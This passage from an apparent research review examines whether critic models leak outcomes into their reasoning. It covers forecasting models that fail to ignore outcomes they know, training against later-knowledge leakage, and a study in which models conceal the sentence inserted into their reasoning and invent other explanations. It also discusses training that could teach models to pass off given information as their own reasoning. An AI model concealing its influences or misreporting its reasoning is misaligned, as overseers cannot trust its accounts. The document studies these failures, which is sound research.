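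The remedy may work less well for a critic, because a critic's reply can contain so little information. The researchers prove a limit on how much an outline can reveal, but one tag chosen from eight can still convey up to 3 bits. That is very little compared with a long answer, but more than the 0.88 bits in the shipping example's reply. If the writer used "backtrack" only after errors, that one tag would reveal the whole reply.

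The proof doesn't cover what the model reveals in the full reasoning, which it writes while seeing the answer. The researchers mention but did not test a stricter version, in which the model writes the reasoning from the outline without seeing the answer. This version would suit a critic better, because the reply could influence the reasoning only through a short outline that a developer could check.

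### Forecasts that are too accurate

A model's forecasting accuracy can also reveal hidden knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 had been settled before any model's training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. The other 276 were settled after all the models' data ended. They told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. If the models had done so, they should have performed about equally well on both groups.

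They did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap between the two groups, and it worked worst on politics, where it closed 33 per cent. Elections and wars get extensive news coverage, which may make their outcomes harder to ignore.

Li and colleagues ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that the newer questions were harder. Human forecasters did almost equally well on both sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. On questions settled in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions settled after both models' training data ended.

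GPT-4o found no references to later events in 98.8 per cent of the reasoning models' written reasoning and 98.2 per cent of the other models'. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o in 94 per cent of a sample of 36. Yet the gap in Brier score between older and newer questions was 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others. The difference between 98.8 and 98.2 per cent is too small to mean much, but these results show that a large leak can occur even when almost none of the texts mention later events.

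In one case, a Gemini model gave a 4 per cent chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, although its reasoning gave 10 to 20 per cent as a rough starting point. The lower figure might have had a legitimate basis, but knowledge of the outcome would also explain it.

The same comparison could be applied to NLAC's corrected thinking. A developer could have another model turn each text into a probability of success, then compare the Brier scores of those probabilities with the scores from blind thinking. In the shipping example, no honest forecaster can average better than 0.21, while thinking that always predicts the true result would score close to 0. The parallel with this study is inexact because its models recalled outcomes from training, whereas NLAC's writer has the reply in its prompt.

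### Training models to recognise later knowledge

Training may do better where instructions fail. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, which defines the rule for admissible facts described earlier, also gives a method for training models to apply it. GPT-5.4 receives a question, a cutoff date and a possible answer. It writes a critique that identifies any facts from after the cutoff, explains why they are inadmissible and gives a verdict. A smaller model learns to write these critiques, but at test time it answers questions without writing one first.

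The researchers measured leakage as the share of questions about later events for which the model gave the real outcome. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leakage fell from 76.75 to 0.75 per cent. Training on correct answers for each cutoff reduced it only to 35.50 per cent, and having the model check its own answers reduced it to 29.50 per cent. For the 14-billion-parameter model, leakage fell from 69.80 to 5.80 per cent.

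The gains were smaller when the models wrote encyclopedia-style articles. The 7-billion-parameter model's leakage fell from 21.82 to 14.04 per cent, and its factual accuracy rose from 61.67 to 66.24 per cent. Critiques that checked only whether facts were true left leakage at 22.01 per cent, so the drop in leakage depended on teaching the model about dates.

The leakage measure used for questions is a poor fit for critics because it counts any correct answer as a leak, including an honest forecast. A model can lower its score by declining to predict, but a critic's job is to predict. A model could also use its knowledge of the outcome to avoid the true answer, which would lower measured leakage while still revealing the outcome to anyone who noticed the pattern.

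The method is more promising for training a verifier to check the critic's thinking. Such a verifier would still miss a writer who mentions the order's date mainly after errors, because the date is admissible. Its accuracy would also depend on the critiques it learned from, and the researchers caution that their quality can vary with the model that writes them.

### Does this training teach models to hide what they know?

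Training on cleanly worded text could also teach a model to hide its own knowledge, because the writer knew a fact and avoided mentioning it.

Some of the prompts seem to call for this. SkillFactory instructs the model to pretend it has not seen the hint. The harsher prompt in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* prohibits "ANY discernible signs" that the model has looked at the solution. NLAC's correction is milder, but it still instructs a model that has read the reply to write that it believes the event will happen.

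Models also often fail to disclose what influenced them. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's thinking that told it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The reason given was either absurd (he was human, and the model hated humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name).

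Without the inserted sentence, the obvious choice appeared in more than 99 per cent of lists. With it, the share fell to between 7 and 44 per cent, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Disclosed an absurd reason (%) | Disclosed a plausible reason (%) |
|---|---|---|
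| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9 | 70.9 |

The models usually made up another explanation, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher, because Hao and colleagues report asking the question after all 30,000 attempts, which would include those where the item was still on the list. The results show that a developer can't rely on asking a model what influenced it, but they can't show that rewriting causes concealment, because these models had not been through NLAC's training.

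The best reason to doubt that NLAC teaches concealment is that the critic never receives the outcome, even during training. To learn concealment, a model would need examples in which its input contains a fact and its output avoids it, and the critic's training has none. When the critic writes "I believe the tool will refuse", it hasn't seen the tool's reply. The belief may be unjustified, but that is a problem of accuracy, not honesty. The same argument applies to STaR, whose training inputs leave out the hint.

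One exception is a critic that memorises which reply followed each conversation, as the student model in Yang and colleagues' work may have memorised links between questions and solutions. If it were given the same conversation again, "I believe the tool will refuse" would be a memory worded as a forecast. Such memorisation shouldn't matter much for new conversations.

The concern is stronger when the model being trained is given the hidden information, as the teacher model is in Penaloza and colleagues' work. By penalising words such as "secret" and "hint", they directly rewarded the teacher for using the information without mentioning it. The stronger version of the outline method also gives models the answer during training, and trains them on reasoning that is supposed to read as if the writer had worked it out. A model trained in either way could learn to pass off information it was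 given as its own reasoning.

Training on temporal critiques is a milder case. The model still has information from after the cutoff and learns to leave it out, but it does so at the user's request, and it learns to write critiques that openly identify the later facts. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning has a worse effect on reasoning models. If training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions, a model that has memorized the outcome can earn both rewards by writing a plausible argument for it. This would explain why the reasoning models had the larger gap, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

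NLAC falls partly between these cases, because the style the model learns as a critic may carry over when it writes targets with the reply in its prompt. It might then keep relying on the reply but stop citing it openly, which would make leaks in later targets harder to find.

The same habit could cause trouble if a company later used the critic to review finished conversations. With the replies in its input, the critic might describe a refusal it had just read as something it expected. Developers could test for this by showing the model replies and asking for verdicts, both before and after training, then comparing how often it acknowledges that a verdict is based on the reply.
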